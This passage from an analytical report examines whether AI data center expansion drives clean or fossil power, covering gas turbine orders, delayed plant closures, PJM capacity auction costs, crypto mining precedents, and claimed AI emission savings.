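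China's mining ban gave researchers a sudden change to study. AI demand has grown steadily, while demand from factories and electric cars has also grown and US energy policy has changed sharply. The evidence so far therefore consists mostly of plans, permits and postponed closures, and working out how much of each is due to AI takes some care.

### What developers plan to build

Companies that build power plants in the United States report their plans to the Energy Information Administration. Taylor and Reolfi (2026) analyzed those reports in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that wants more clean power. By the second quarter of 2026, developers and utilities had about 285 GW planned or under construction, nearly all of it due by 2031. Most of it is clean. Taylor and Reolfi count wind, solar, hydropower, geothermal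 and batteries as clean, but not nuclear. A quarter earlier, the clean part was 222 GW, 85 percent of it solar farms and batteries, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Clean Power Maintains Strong Lead, Faces Challenges Due to Administration Policy Reversals*.

Clean power leads by roughly three to one in capacity, but the lead shrinks after adjusting for running hours. Batteries generate no electricity, and 1 GW of efficient gas plants running 60 percent of the time can generate as much electricity as 2.4 GW of solar. Taylor and Reolfi found that, with this adjustment, planned gas is now comparable to planned wind and solar.

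The gas revival is recent. Planned fossil capacity fell from about 47 GW in 2016 to roughly a third of that in 2022, and has risen since. Planned solar and battery capacity peaked in 2024, at 99.2 GW and 52.7 GW. During 2025, developers canceled 4.7 percent of the clean capacity they had planned at the start of the year (13.1 of 281.7 GW), compared with 2.9 percent of the fossil capacity (1.5 of 51.6 GW). The gap in gigawatts is large partly because developers had planned far more clean capacity. At the fossil rate, they would still have canceled about 8 GW of clean projects, about 5 GW less than they did.

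Much of the new clean capacity is already running, but very little of the new gas capacity is. Developers opened a record amount of clean capacity in 2025, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. Saw Record New Clean Power Capacity Last Year*. AI companies deserve some of the credit, since technology firms signed around 40 percent of corporate renewable power contracts worldwide that year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

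If 60 GW of gas plants open and run 60 percent of the time, they will emit about 126 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. National emissions could still fall if old coal plants closed and the gas plants replaced the same amount of power, but emissions would rise if the gas plants only served new demand.

### Closures that did not happen

Owners retired less than 1 GW of coal capacity in 2025, the least since 2009. Taylor and Reolfi report that the owners cited forecasts of rising demand, worries about reliability and federal action. A gigawatt of coal capacity that stays open and runs 40 percent of the time emits about 3.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Cryptocurrency miners revived individual coal plants by signing contracts with their owners, but AI demand can keep a plant open without a contract, because a utility that expects a shortage will keep the plant anyway.

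The link to data centers is easier to see in Illinois, where a 2021 law had put fossil plants on a path to closure. On 16 November 2026, state regulators proposed letting 11 gas- and oil-fired plants run for up to three more years, until 2033, according to a Chicago Tribune story summarized in *Isabel’s morning briefing* (Miller, 2026). The regulators expect rising demand, mostly from data centers, to leave downstate Illinois short of power as soon as 2027 and northern Illinois short from 2030. Chase (2026) writes in *AI data centers block pollution and climate efforts in Illinois* that fossil plants "will need to operate a little longer".

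Federal support for coal can't explain Illinois's proposal to delay closing gas and oil plants, which the state has been trying to shut. But the shortage is a forecast, and opponents plan to contest the delay next year before the state's utility commission and in the legislature. A bill to limit data centers' effects on the state's water, energy and electricity bills has stalled, and Gopal (2026), in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, reports that its last chance comes in January. The delay may add little carbon dioxide, since many old gas and oil plants run only at peak hours, but it matters more to people who live beside them.

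### What Washington changed at the same time

The national figures are harder to attribute to AI because federal policy changed at the same time. A 2025 law ended the wind and solar tax credits early. Taylor and Reolfi also list tariffs, a ban on importing solar inverters (the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid), blocked permits on federal land and payments to offshore wind developers to cancel projects. The federal government repealed greenhouse gas rules, ordered coal plants to stay open and offered money for new ones. Courts have reversed some of these actions.

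Other things changed too. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that American power companies burned more coal in 2025 because gas was expensive. Grid operators in California, New York and New England had delayed or paused new applications to connect plants while they cleared their backlogs. Enverus, an energy data company, expects 2026 to be a low point for new applications, partly because of these delays and pauses, according to its *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*. In February 2026 the federal government closed $26.5 billion in loans to two utilities in Georgia and Alabama. The loans will help build or upgrade 16.7 GW of gas, nuclear, hydropower and other projects, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Southern Company*.

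| Rival explanation | What it could account for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Early end of wind and solar tax credits | Fewer new clean projects since mid-2025; part of the 2025 record, if developers rushed to qualify | The rise in gas plans and in clean cancellations, both of which began in 2022 |
| Tariffs, import bans and blocked permits | Higher costs and more cancellations for solar, batteries and offshore wind | The growth of gas, since tariffs also raise the price of its equipment |
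| Federal orders to keep coal plants open | Much of the drop in coal closures | The Illinois proposal |
| Expensive gas in 2025 | Higher coal output and better profits for coal plants | Plans for new gas plants, which expensive fuel should discourage |
| Paused grid applications | Fewer new projects in three regions | Cancellations of projects already under way |
| Federal loans | Cheaper new capacity in Georgia and Alabama | Gas plans elsewhere |

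The orders to keep coal plants open may be the largest reason for the low number of closures. In May 2025, days before the 1.4 GW J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to retire, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay open. If Campbell had closed, the year's total would have more than doubled. In June 2026 the government ordered a coal plant near Orlando to stay open past its retirement date.

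But the orders are partly linked to AI. ABC News reports that the AI boom prompted utilities, plant owners and the federal government to keep aging coal plants running. Data centers could be the reason for the orders or only the justification for them. The administration also pays for new coal plants, so it would probably have protected some old ones without the AI boom.

The end of the tax credits could matter more for emissions than the data centers. In Holland and colleagues' long-run model, making wind and solar 25 percent cheaper cut US power-sector emissions by 209 million tons a year. Bruno and colleagues assumed a subsidy of that size. The IEA expects American data centers to use 202 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. If gas plants supplied all of that, emissions would rise by about 81 million tons a year.

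The two causes also make each other worse. In Holland and colleagues' model, without the cheaper wind and solar, a steady new user added about 0.34 tons per megawatt-hour. In Bruno and colleagues' model of Texas, with the cheaper wind and solar, it added about 0.115. Across 202 TWh, those rates come to 69 million tons and 23 million. The comparison is rough because one model covers the whole country and the other a single windy state. Still, it suggests that the same data centers might do about three times as much damage without the subsidy, so the blame can't be divided neatly between AI and Washington.

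Orders for gas turbines give a better idea of AI's own share. American buyers ordered roughly 54 GW of turbines in 2025. The IEA traced about 10 percent of that directly to data centers, and another 24 GW came from states that have many data centers or are adding them quickly. AI's share is therefore between a tenth and just over half. The upper part of that range seems more likely, because the IEA expects data centers to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030. But orders also rose sharply in states with few data centers. Buyers outside the United States, who placed nearly 60 percent of the world's orders, raised theirs by a third, and little of that increase was due to AI.

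### Data centers with their own gas plants

Some data center developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building power plants on site, and almost all of those plants burn gas. The size of the trend depends on which stage of development one counts.

| Stage | Gas capacity for data centers | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, planned or under construction | Over 100 GW | Worldwide, mostly US, early 2026 |
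| Holding a state permit | About 26 GW | Texas, November 2026 |
| Land cleared or buildings visible, out of 50 GW tracked by satellite | About 10 GW | Mostly US, February 2026 |
| Completed, out of the same 50 GW | About 2.5 GW | Mostly US, February 2026 |
| IEA projection for 2030 | 15 to 27 GW | Worldwide |

The 50 GW is the combined capacity of 63 plants that the IEA could follow in satellite images. Over a year, the share with no sign of construction fell only from nearly 90 percent to 75 percent. The projected 15 to 27 GW of capacity would also serve a smaller amount of demand, because turbines break down and need maintenance. A site without a grid connection needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines for every gigawatt it uses. On that basis, the IEA expects on-site plants to cover 6 to 13 percent of the growth in US data center capacity to 2030.

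Texas has since issued permits for 26 GW, according to a November newsletter by Thomas (2026) of the energy tracker Cleanview. That nearly equals the top of the IEA's range for the whole world in 2030, so either the range is too low or many permits will go unused. One new permit allows 620 gas engines at Frontier, a campus under construction for OpenAI northeast of Abilene. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had told federal regulators that every AI facility could be a testbed for clean baseload power.

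Texas is likely to issue more data center permits before 19 January, when governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office. She has promised to pause new permits but says she cannot stop data centers that already have them. State regulators have let data centers start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026).

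Anthropic also took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio firm, for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report described by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*.

Additionality applies to gas as well as to wind. The leading turbine makers can build 50 to 60 GW a year, and the wait for a new turbine can exceed five years. While factories are full, a company that takes over another buyer's order may get turbines that would have burned gas for that buyer anyway, so the purchase adds less to emissions than it appears to. This effect lasts only until the factories expand, and heavy demand persuades their owners to expand.

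On-site gas is also expensive. If turbines are available only 85 percent of the time, the IEA puts the cost at $180 to $220 a megawatt-hour, while large industrial users in Texas can pay as little as $60 for grid power. The difference is 5 to 7 percent of the revenue from a GPU rented at $3 an hour. Hourly matching added about $26 a megawatt-hour in Giovanniello and Mallapragada's Texas study, so an AI company willing to pay for its own turbines could afford a good deal of clean power. It buys turbines to get power sooner, although the IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster, given the wait for turbines.

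Some on-site projects combine gas with renewables. In June 2026 Google and the energy developer Intersect launched the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle, where wind and solar farms, batteries and gas plants totaling over 1 GW will stand beside a data center, according to Patel (2026) in POWER magazine. Square proposed a similar arrangement for miners in 2021, but Google can afford to get the farms built.

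### Abilene, from wind power to gas turbines

Lancium's Abilene campus, planned in 2021 for bitcoin mining, became the first site of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build 10 GW of data centers. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* uses permits, company statements and satellite images to reconstruct the site's development. Crusoe began clearing land for the data center in June 2024 and for gas turbines that December. The first 200 MW of computing was running by September 2025, and builders finished 360 MW of turbines in January 2026.

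Crusoe says the site draws mainly on the grid and its growing supply of renewable energy. Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) instead describes a site powered mainly by gas and supplemented by wind, solar and batteries. Crusoe's account fits the early months better, since the first computers started about four months before the turbines were complete. After that, which account is right depends on how many hours the turbines run.

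If the campus reaches its planned 1.2 GW and uses three-quarters of that on average, it will consume 7.9 TWh a year. If the 360 MW of turbines run 80 percent of the time, they will supply about a third of that and emit around 1.3 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The site would still get most of its power from the grid, as Crusoe says. If the turbines run only as backup, for 200 hours a year, they will emit about 36,000 tons.

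Crusoe has ordered 29 large turbines in all, nearly 1 GW, without saying where they will go. Cleanview thinks most could be for Abilene, where they and the smaller turbines would total about 1.2 GW. By the IEA's rule, running a 1.2 GW site entirely on its own turbines would take 1.6 to 2 GW, so even the full order is consistent with a campus that also uses grid power. Cleanview expects the turbines to become backup once the full grid connection is ready. A data center in Tennessee has already scaled down more than 400 MW of turbines after getting a 150 MW grid connection and batteries.

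At first, burning gas on site emits about as much carbon dioxide as burning it at a distant plant. Turbines of the efficiency the IEA assumes emit about 0.5 tons per megawatt-hour, and the short-run rate for the Rockdale mine is about 0.54, based on Guidi and colleagues' figures. Over time, though, demand on the grid raises prices and may persuade someone to build a wind farm. A data center running on its own gas has no such effect, so the more Abilene uses its turbines, the weaker the case that it is speeding up clean power.

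The wind and solar farms that attracted Lancium were already there, so they don't support that claim either. A cryptocurrency mine at the site could have done without gas turbines by shutting down when the wind was low and power was expensive, but an AI operator has little reason to do that.

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a 600 MW expansion at Abilene and said it would expand at other sites instead. Cleanview's figure of 1.2 GW for the Abilene campus is better than Argus's figure of up to 5 GW under development there, because the 4.5 GW that OpenAI and Oracle announced in July 2025 was for Stargate sites around the country.

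### Demand that may never arrive

The dropped expansion was the size of a large power plant, and utilities across Texas are planning for many customers who might also drop their plans. The state's grid operator forecasts that peak demand will reach 200 GW by 2030, up from under 90 GW today. Joshua Rhodes, who carried out the Lancium-sponsored study, told Argus he expects about 20 percent of the headline numbers to materialize, based on the record of power plants that applied to connect to the grid.

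National figures support his doubts. The IEA expects US data center capacity to grow from 52 GW in 2025 to 100 GW in 2030. That is less than half the growth forecast for Texas alone, although the Texas forecast also includes mining and factories. *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026) reports a much higher projection from Bank of America analysts, who expect data center demand to exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. That shortfall is twice the total growth the IEA expects, so one of the two must be badly wrong. The IEA's figure seems more reliable because it starts from shipments of servers, which are harder to exaggerate than applications for power.

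If the forecasts are too high, developers will cancel many of the planned gas plants, and the gas boom will be smaller than the pipeline suggests. They will also cancel some solar and wind farms that counted on the same customers. But a utility that keeps a coal plant open for data centers that never come will still have burned the coal, and plants already under construction will probably open. A solar farm without its expected customer would cut emissions by replacing gas or coal power. Building too much would therefore be good for the climate if most of the surplus were clean, but gas now makes up about half of what developers plan, after adjusting for how many hours each type of plant runs.

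### China, Europe and the global mix

Outside the United States, the sources of electricity for data centers vary widely. The demand figures below come from the IEA's 2026 report, and the supply figures come from its *Energy supply for AI* (2025).

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center use, 2025 | 224 TWh | 117 TWh | 72 TWh |
| Projected use, 2030 | 426 TWh | 277 TWh | 114 TWh |
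| Main sources in the 2025 report | Gas over 40%, renewables 24%, nuclear about 20%, coal about 15% | Coal nearly 70%, renewables nearly 20%, nuclear nearly 10% | Mostly renewables and nuclear |
| Expected supply by 2030 | Gas adds over 130 TWh, renewables 110 TWh | Coal and renewables each add nearly 90 TWh | Renewables and nuclear reach 85% |

The IEA now expects renewables to supply about 360 TWh to data centers worldwide in 2030. That is over 200 TWh more than today, and the increase would cover roughly two-fifths of the growth in data centers' electricity use. The IEA expects gas to more than double to about 340 TWh, nuclear to rise from 75 to nearly 120 TWh, and coal to still provide about a fifth of the total, mainly in China.

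This outlook is less favorable than a year earlier, although the IEA's projection of total demand has barely changed. The growth rate in its 2025 report implied about 400 TWh of renewables in 2030. That report also projected that emissions from data centers' electricity would peak at around 320 million tons by 2030 and then decline slightly, while the 2026 report projects about 350 million tons in 2035.

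The IEA bases these supply figures mostly on the mix of local grids, so they don't show that data centers caused anyone to build renewables. Europe's data centers look clean largely because they connected to grids that already had a lot of nuclear, hydropower and wind.

China's data centers run mostly on coal, but growth in renewables reduced the country's use of coal for power in 2025. Data centers use about 1 percent of China's electricity, too little to have driven that change or prevented it. The government requires some provinces to place data centers alongside renewable power and steers new ones toward the sunny and windy west, including Inner Mongolia, which shut down its bitcoin miners in 2021.

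## Electricity bills and the emission savings claimed for AI

AI developers also defend their expansion by citing wider benefits, including lower electricity bills for other customers and emission cuts that people achieve by using AI. To support the first claim, a company has to show that other customers pay less than they would without its data center. To support the second, it has to show that the cuts depend on building more data centers and exceed what those data centers emit.

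### How one customer changes another's bill

Suppose a utility sells 100 TWh a year. Its plants and lines cost $6 billion a year however much it sells, and fuel costs $30 a megawatt-hour, so customers pay $90 a megawatt-hour on average. Data centers then add 10 TWh of demand. If the existing plants can supply that at $40 a megawatt-hour, total costs rise to $9.4 billion, but the average falls to about $85 because the utility spreads its fixed costs over more sales. If the utility also has to build plants and lines costing $1 billion a year, the average rises to about $95. The average falls only if the added electricity costs less than $90 a megawatt-hour to supply.

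A lower average doesn't guarantee that households pay less. In the cheap case, if the data centers pay $60 a megawatt-hour, everyone else's average falls to $88. If the utility charges them $35 to win their business, everyone else's average rises slightly, to $90.50. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a Harvard paper, describes how utilities can fund such discounts through the prices they charge the public.

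Customers can also miss out on lower bills if regulators set rates using old sales figures. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining updated costs with past sales when they request new rates. In the example, dividing $9.4 billion by the old 100 TWh gives a rate of $94 per MWh, and the utility keeps the extra revenue from the data centers.

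In much of the United States, utilities buy power on a wholesale market, where the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for everyone. A new customer can therefore raise the price of every megawatt-hour other people buy, even if it pays its own bill in full.

### Mining towns in upstate New York

Cryptocurrency mining provided an early test. Miners came to upstate New York for its cold weather and cheap hydropower. Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, found evidence of mines in 15 communities there and asked what the mines cost other electricity customers.

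Electricity prices and consumption affect each other, so Benetton and colleagues used changes in the bitcoin price to separate the two effects, as Papp and colleagues did in their study of Scrubgrass. Miners use more power when bitcoin is worth more, while few households do. A 10 percent rise in the bitcoin price was associated with a rise of about 1.4 percent in the local wholesale price of electricity. In the main estimate, household consumption fell by only 0.7 percent for each 10 percent rise in the electricity price, so most of the increase went onto households' bills.

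Bitcoin rose from about $600 in 2016 to $7,500 in 2018. Benetton and colleagues calculated bills at both prices and treated the difference as the cost of mining:

| | Extra cost per customer per year | Total for upstate New York |
|---|---|---|
| Households | $88 | $204 million |
| Small businesses | $168 | $92 million |
| Extra local tax revenue | | About $40 million, or 14% of the losses |

The $88 is probably too high. The estimates imply that mining raised wholesale power prices by more than 40 percent across the whole region, which is a lot for mines in 15 communities. Bitcoin's price also peaked in December 2017, just before a severe cold snap made natural gas very expensive in the Northeast. The equations control for temperature but not for the price of gas, so some of the increase attributed to mining may be due to expensive gas.

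The effect is more believable in Plattsburgh, a small city where miners accounted for about 10 percent of demand in early 2018. The city had to buy extra power at higher prices that winter, and household bills rose by nearly $10 a month. Business consumption in the city rose by almost 150 percent in January, while consumption in the neighboring town of Peru followed its usual seasonal pattern. Plattsburgh soon stopped accepting new mines.

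The gains and losses were also spread unevenly. Everyone upstate paid the higher electricity price, but only towns in counties with mines collected the taxes, which came to about $70 a person. A family of three in one of those towns might have received $210 in public services for the $88 it paid, while a family two counties away paid $88 and received nothing. Benetton and colleagues estimate that power companies' revenue also rose by up to $415 million, which would mean at least $62 million in extra profit.

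In China, provinces fixed the price of electricity, so a shortage could not raise bills. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 inland cities that had cryptocurrency mines with others that did not. After miners arrived, investment fell by about 19 percent and wages by 10 percent relative to the other cities. These effects seem very large for one industry, but a decline makes sense if miners took power that factories would have used.

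### Data centers and rates before 2025

The best evidence for the AI industry's side comes from EPRI, which electric utilities largely fund. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates how data centers, excluding cryptocurrency mines, affected household rates from 2015 to 2024.

Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers appear to keep bills down even if they had no effect. To get around this, Watten and colleagues used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along those highways, and data centers need fast cable, so states with more planned miles attracted more data centers. After controlling for population and economic output, the plan should affect today's electricity prices only through data centers.

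Watten and colleagues report that doubling a state's data center capacity cut household rates by 3.5 percent, and that growth from 2019 to 2024 cut them by 6 percent. The first figure should be about 2.4 percent, because their equation uses logarithms. The second assumes that the effect was as strong in 2019–2024 as over the whole decade. When they estimated those years separately, the effect was half as strong, which lowers the 6 percent to a little under 3.

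A deeper problem with the design is that the highway plan never changes, so it can't explain why rates moved within a state. The estimate comes largely from comparing price levels in states of the same region, so a state that had cheap power long before its data centers arrived counts as evidence that they lower rates. Watten and colleagues found no effect when they looked at year-to-year changes. They think the benefit takes time to appear, which is possible. The study is therefore decent evidence that data centers did not raise average household rates before 2025, and weaker evidence that they lowered them.

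Other work from the period mostly agrees. According to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that rates rose less where demand grew, except in the grid operator PJM's region. E3's earlier study for the Virginia legislature found no sign that data centers had shifted costs onto households. In a study of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, E3 calculated that each site paid its utility about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. A Georgia Tech paper, however, found that rates rose slightly in some counties after their first data center opened.

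NetChoice, a trade group that represents large technology companies, reported the EPRI result under the headline *New Study Confirms What We've Been Saying: Data Centers Are Lowering Your Electric Bill*. The headline uses the present tense, but the data end in 2024. Watten and colleagues themselves warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect, and that if the expected demand never arrives, other customers would be left paying for unused plants.

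### The capacity auctions

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, including the world's largest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia. It holds auctions that set what power plants are paid to be available in a future year, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The last column below shows the yearly cost for a household that needs 3 kilowatts at the peak, if its supplier buys all of that capacity at the auction price. The prices come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

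| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Cost for the household |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $356 |

A temporary price cap held down the last three prices. The increase began in June 2025, just after the EPRI data end, so data centers could have been harmless to bills until 2024 and raised them afterward.

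PJM's independent market monitor estimates how much data centers add to capacity auction costs by calculating what the auctions would have cost without them. It attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38 percent, to data centers, as Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Over four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them. That $29.4 billion is about $440 for each person in the region, though businesses, including the data centers, pay part of it. Most of the charge is for data centers that have not been built yet. In the December 2025 auction, these accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers, according to Utility Dive.

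The monitor's method somewhat overstates the total. It assumes the same power plants would have stayed open without data centers, but low prices would probably have led more old plants to close, and prices would then have risen anyway. Also, some utilities own their plants and don't pay the auction price on all their capacity.

High prices have brought in little new capacity, though that is their purpose. At $325 a megawatt-day, a plant earns about $119,000 per megawatt each year, more than twice what a gas peaker cost in the Texas model by Bruno and colleagues. But only about 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July 2026 was new or upgraded, according to Power Magazine, and PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target (PJM, 2026). The New Jersey report explains that investors hesitate because nobody knows how much data center demand will appear and because PJM may change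 the auction rules. So far customers have paid mostly the owners of existing plants, many of which burn coal or gas.

Data centers are one of several reasons bills have risen. Average US electricity prices have gone up almost 29 percent since 2019, and Rhodium Group also points to gas exports, armed conflicts and higher costs for wind and solar. In PJM, total wholesale costs rose 46 percent in 2026, to $56.7 billion by August, and the monitor attributed 9 percent of that to data center demand (Howland, August 2026). In Illinois, however, customers of the two main utilities pay 29 to 50 percent more for supply than they did two years ago. In *Data centers and your electric bills*, Sherman (2026) of the Citizens Utility Board traces most of that increase to the auctions.

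### What a pledge to pay your own way covers

In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising that data centers will not raise consumers' bills. A company can pay for its own substation, power line and electricity and still break this promise, because its demand can raise the auction price that everyone pays. If a new data center raises that price by $1 a megawatt-day, customers across PJM pay $50 million more a year. Anthropic's own promise, made a month earlier, also covers such price effects, though it will be difficult to work out how much one company moved the price.

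PJM has proposed a more direct remedy, which Chilsen (2026) describes in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*. New users of 50 MW or more would have to arrange their own capacity. Beginning in June 2027, PJM would cut off users without their own capacity when the grid is short of power, and it would stop counting them as demand in the auction. This would prevent the cost, but only if the companies arrange capacity that would not have been built anyway.

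The next auction was due in December 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone it until the data centers were removed from the forecast. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions for no reason.

### Billions of tons, on paper

The other claim is that using AI will cut emissions. In a 2025 report on energy and AI, the International Energy Agency estimated that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, about 5 percent of emissions from energy. The agency took examples of AI saving energy in factories, vehicles and buildings and calculated the effect if such uses became widespread. It left out any scientific breakthroughs. The saving would be three to four times what the agency expected data centers to emit in 2035. But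 the agency warned that nothing under way would ensure such wide adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal.

The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues reached a larger figure in *Green and intelligent*, also published in 2025. They looked at three sectors and estimated how much faster AI could spread low-carbon products in each:

| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 (billion tons a year) |
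|---|---|---|
| Power | Get more out of wind and solar farms | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes good and cheap enough for more people to switch | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars | Speed up the move to electric and shared cars | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2 to 5.4 |

The paper compares this saving with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tons of extra emissions from data centers. In the highest estimate of the saving, more than half comes from changes in what people eat, and these changes also explain almost all of the gap between the low and high estimates. The estimated saving therefore depends less on AI than on how many people will give up beef once a good substitute exists.

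A third figure, more widely repeated than the other two, is Boston Consulting Group's estimate that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Google has cited it. The researcher Ketan Joshi traced it to a 2021 article in which the consultancy gave its experience with clients as the basis. Joshi's *The AI Climate Hoax*, a 2026 audit for a group of environmental organizations that campaign against data center growth, examined 154 claims that AI helps the climate. About a quarter cited published academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. A claim without a citation may still be true, but an uncited number is not a sound basis for a calculation.

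### From a possible saving to a real one

All three figures are projections. Measured savings are much smaller. In 2016 Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind used machine learning to control the cooling in a Google data center and cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. In a 2023 trial with American Airlines, pilots on 70 flights used AI forecasts to avoid air where planes leave contrails, the heat-trapping clouds that form behind aircraft. These flights left 54 percent fewer contrails but burned about 2 percent more fuel.

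Google calculated that five of its products, including Nest thermostats and the fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, helped others avoid 26 million tons of emissions in 2024. That is more than twice the emissions from Google's own electricity use, based on the mix of power on local grids. The estimate falls between a measurement and a projection, because many people use the products but the saving depends on what Google assumes they would have done without them.

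The kind of AI also matters. Thermostats, route planners and cooling systems run on small, specialized models, and Nest began selling its thermostat in 2011. Joshi found no case in which a chatbot such as Gemini or Copilot had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Large models could still produce savings that nobody attributes to them. They now write a lot of software, and an engineer could use one to build a kiln controller in a week instead of months. But most of the evidence for savings comes from small models, while companies are building data centers mostly for large ones.

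The saving may not need another data center. A program that runs a cement kiln fits on a few servers. The obstacles the International Energy Agency lists are mainly poor data, missing skills and equipment, and regulation, and more computing power removes none of these. A saving that would happen without the new data center doesn't offset any of that center's emissions.

Finally, people use more of something when AI makes it cheaper. If better routing cuts the cost of a delivery, shops may send more deliveries. Oil companies use AI too, and in 2019 ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's cloud and data tools could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Burning that oil would emit about 8 million tons a year, nearly a third of the saving Google claims, although some of it would replace oil from elsewhere.

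These steps fit into one line of arithmetic:

net saving = S × a × d × (1 − r) − E

S is the possible saving, a the share of it that people actually adopt, d the share that depends on the additional data centers, r the share lost to extra use, and E the additional data centers' emissions. The International Energy Agency's figure for S is 1,400 million tons. The agency put data center emissions at about 180 million tons in its 2025 report and now expects about 350 million in 2035, so E is roughly 170 million. With full adoption and no extra use, the saving equals E if d is 12 percent. If people adopt half of the applications and extra use cancels a fifth of the saving, d has to be 30 percent. With Stern and colleagues' numbers, the break-even value of d ranges from 7 to 50 percent, assuming full adoption and no extra use.

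The claim could be true, since a fairly small d would be enough. But none of these studies estimates d, and the evidence about small models suggests that it is low today.

### Counting only what the next data center changes

The same reasoning works for any benefit, including medical research or cheaper software. Call the total benefit B and the total cost C, and compare a world with the additional data centers (1) to a world without them (0):

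net benefit of scaling = (B₁ − B₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Companies often compare the total benefit of AI (B₁) with the emissions added by one more data center (C₁ − C₀). Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and attribute the whole industry's emissions to a single new data center.

Mining does badly on this test. Another mine makes the bitcoin network somewhat harder to attack but produces no extra coins, so B₁ − B₀ is small. Papp and colleagues compared the carbon damage from Scrubgrass with the value that mining added, and they counted the miners' revenue as a benefit. This overstates the benefit, since most of that revenue would otherwise have gone to other miners.

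More AI computing does produce more answers, code and research. At $3 an hour, a GPU brings in about $2,200 for each megawatt-hour it uses. If a gas plant supplies that power, it emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide, which does about $76 of climate damage at $190 a ton. Revenue is a rough guide to benefit, because much of it pays for chips and customers may value the service at more than its price. Even so, the gap is wide enough that more AI computing could well be worth its climate damage while still raising emissions. This comparison leaves out any risks from the AI systems themselves, which need to be assessed separately.

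A positive total can also hide large losses for some people, so the test should state who receives what:

| Who | What they gain from more data centers | What they pay or lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their customers | Profits, and the use of more AI | Chips, buildings and power |
| Owners of existing power plants | Higher prices for the same output | Very little |
| Households and small firms on a tight grid | Whatever AI they use | Higher bills, such as their part of PJM's $29.4 billion |
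| Places that host data centers | Tax revenue and some jobs | Noise, new power lines and sometimes gas turbines |
| People who live near old fossil plants | Whatever AI they use | Dirtier air, as happened near plants that supplied miners |
| Everyone, including later generations | Emission savings that need the extra computing | Emissions from the extra electricity |

In the Georgia Tech paper, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found that metropolitan counties captured most of the local economic benefits, while many rural counties saw little improvement (Benzinga). The companies in the first row probably earn enough to compensate the households in the third. They have in effect pledged to do so, and customers could check those pledges against their bills if PJM's market monitor published each company's effect on the auction price.

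## The evidence that would settle the claim

A company that promises to speed up clean power rarely says how much it will add or by when, so almost any outcome can count as success. Testing the promise requires an amount and a date. A hypothetical 1 GW AI campus that draws 900 MW on average would use 7.9 TWh a year. On a grid that is 40 percent clean, it would raise the clean share only if it led to more than 3.2 TWh a year of clean generation that would not otherwise exist, and it would lower emissions only if it led to more than 7.9 TWh. Supplying those amounts from solar alone would take about 1.4 GW and 3.6 GW of new farms, respectively.

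Existing plants supply almost any new user at first, so a poor result after one year proves little. But without a deadline, the company can always reply that its wind farms are on the way. Five years seems a fair deadline for the main verdict, since Amazon says the longest waits for a grid connection are about that long. Some warning signs should appear much sooner.

### Which plants run more

The best records are for fossil plants. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the hourly output of nearly every fossil plant larger than 25 MW. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes monthly generation for other plants and hourly totals by fuel for each part of the grid. The EIA's electric power program consists of ten surveys (EIA, 2025).

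With these records, researchers could repeat George and colleagues' difference-in-differences comparison for AI campuses instead of mining, plant by plant and adjusting for weather and fuel prices. The "before" period has to end when the company announces the campus, because a utility may decide to keep an old coal plant open as soon as it expects the demand.

If the AI developers are right, the fossil share of the extra generation should fall over time. Fossil plants met about 85 percent of miners' demand in roughly the first two years, and an AI campus could easily start at a similar share. By year five, the share should be under 60 percent on this grid. A share still above 90 percent would count against the claim.

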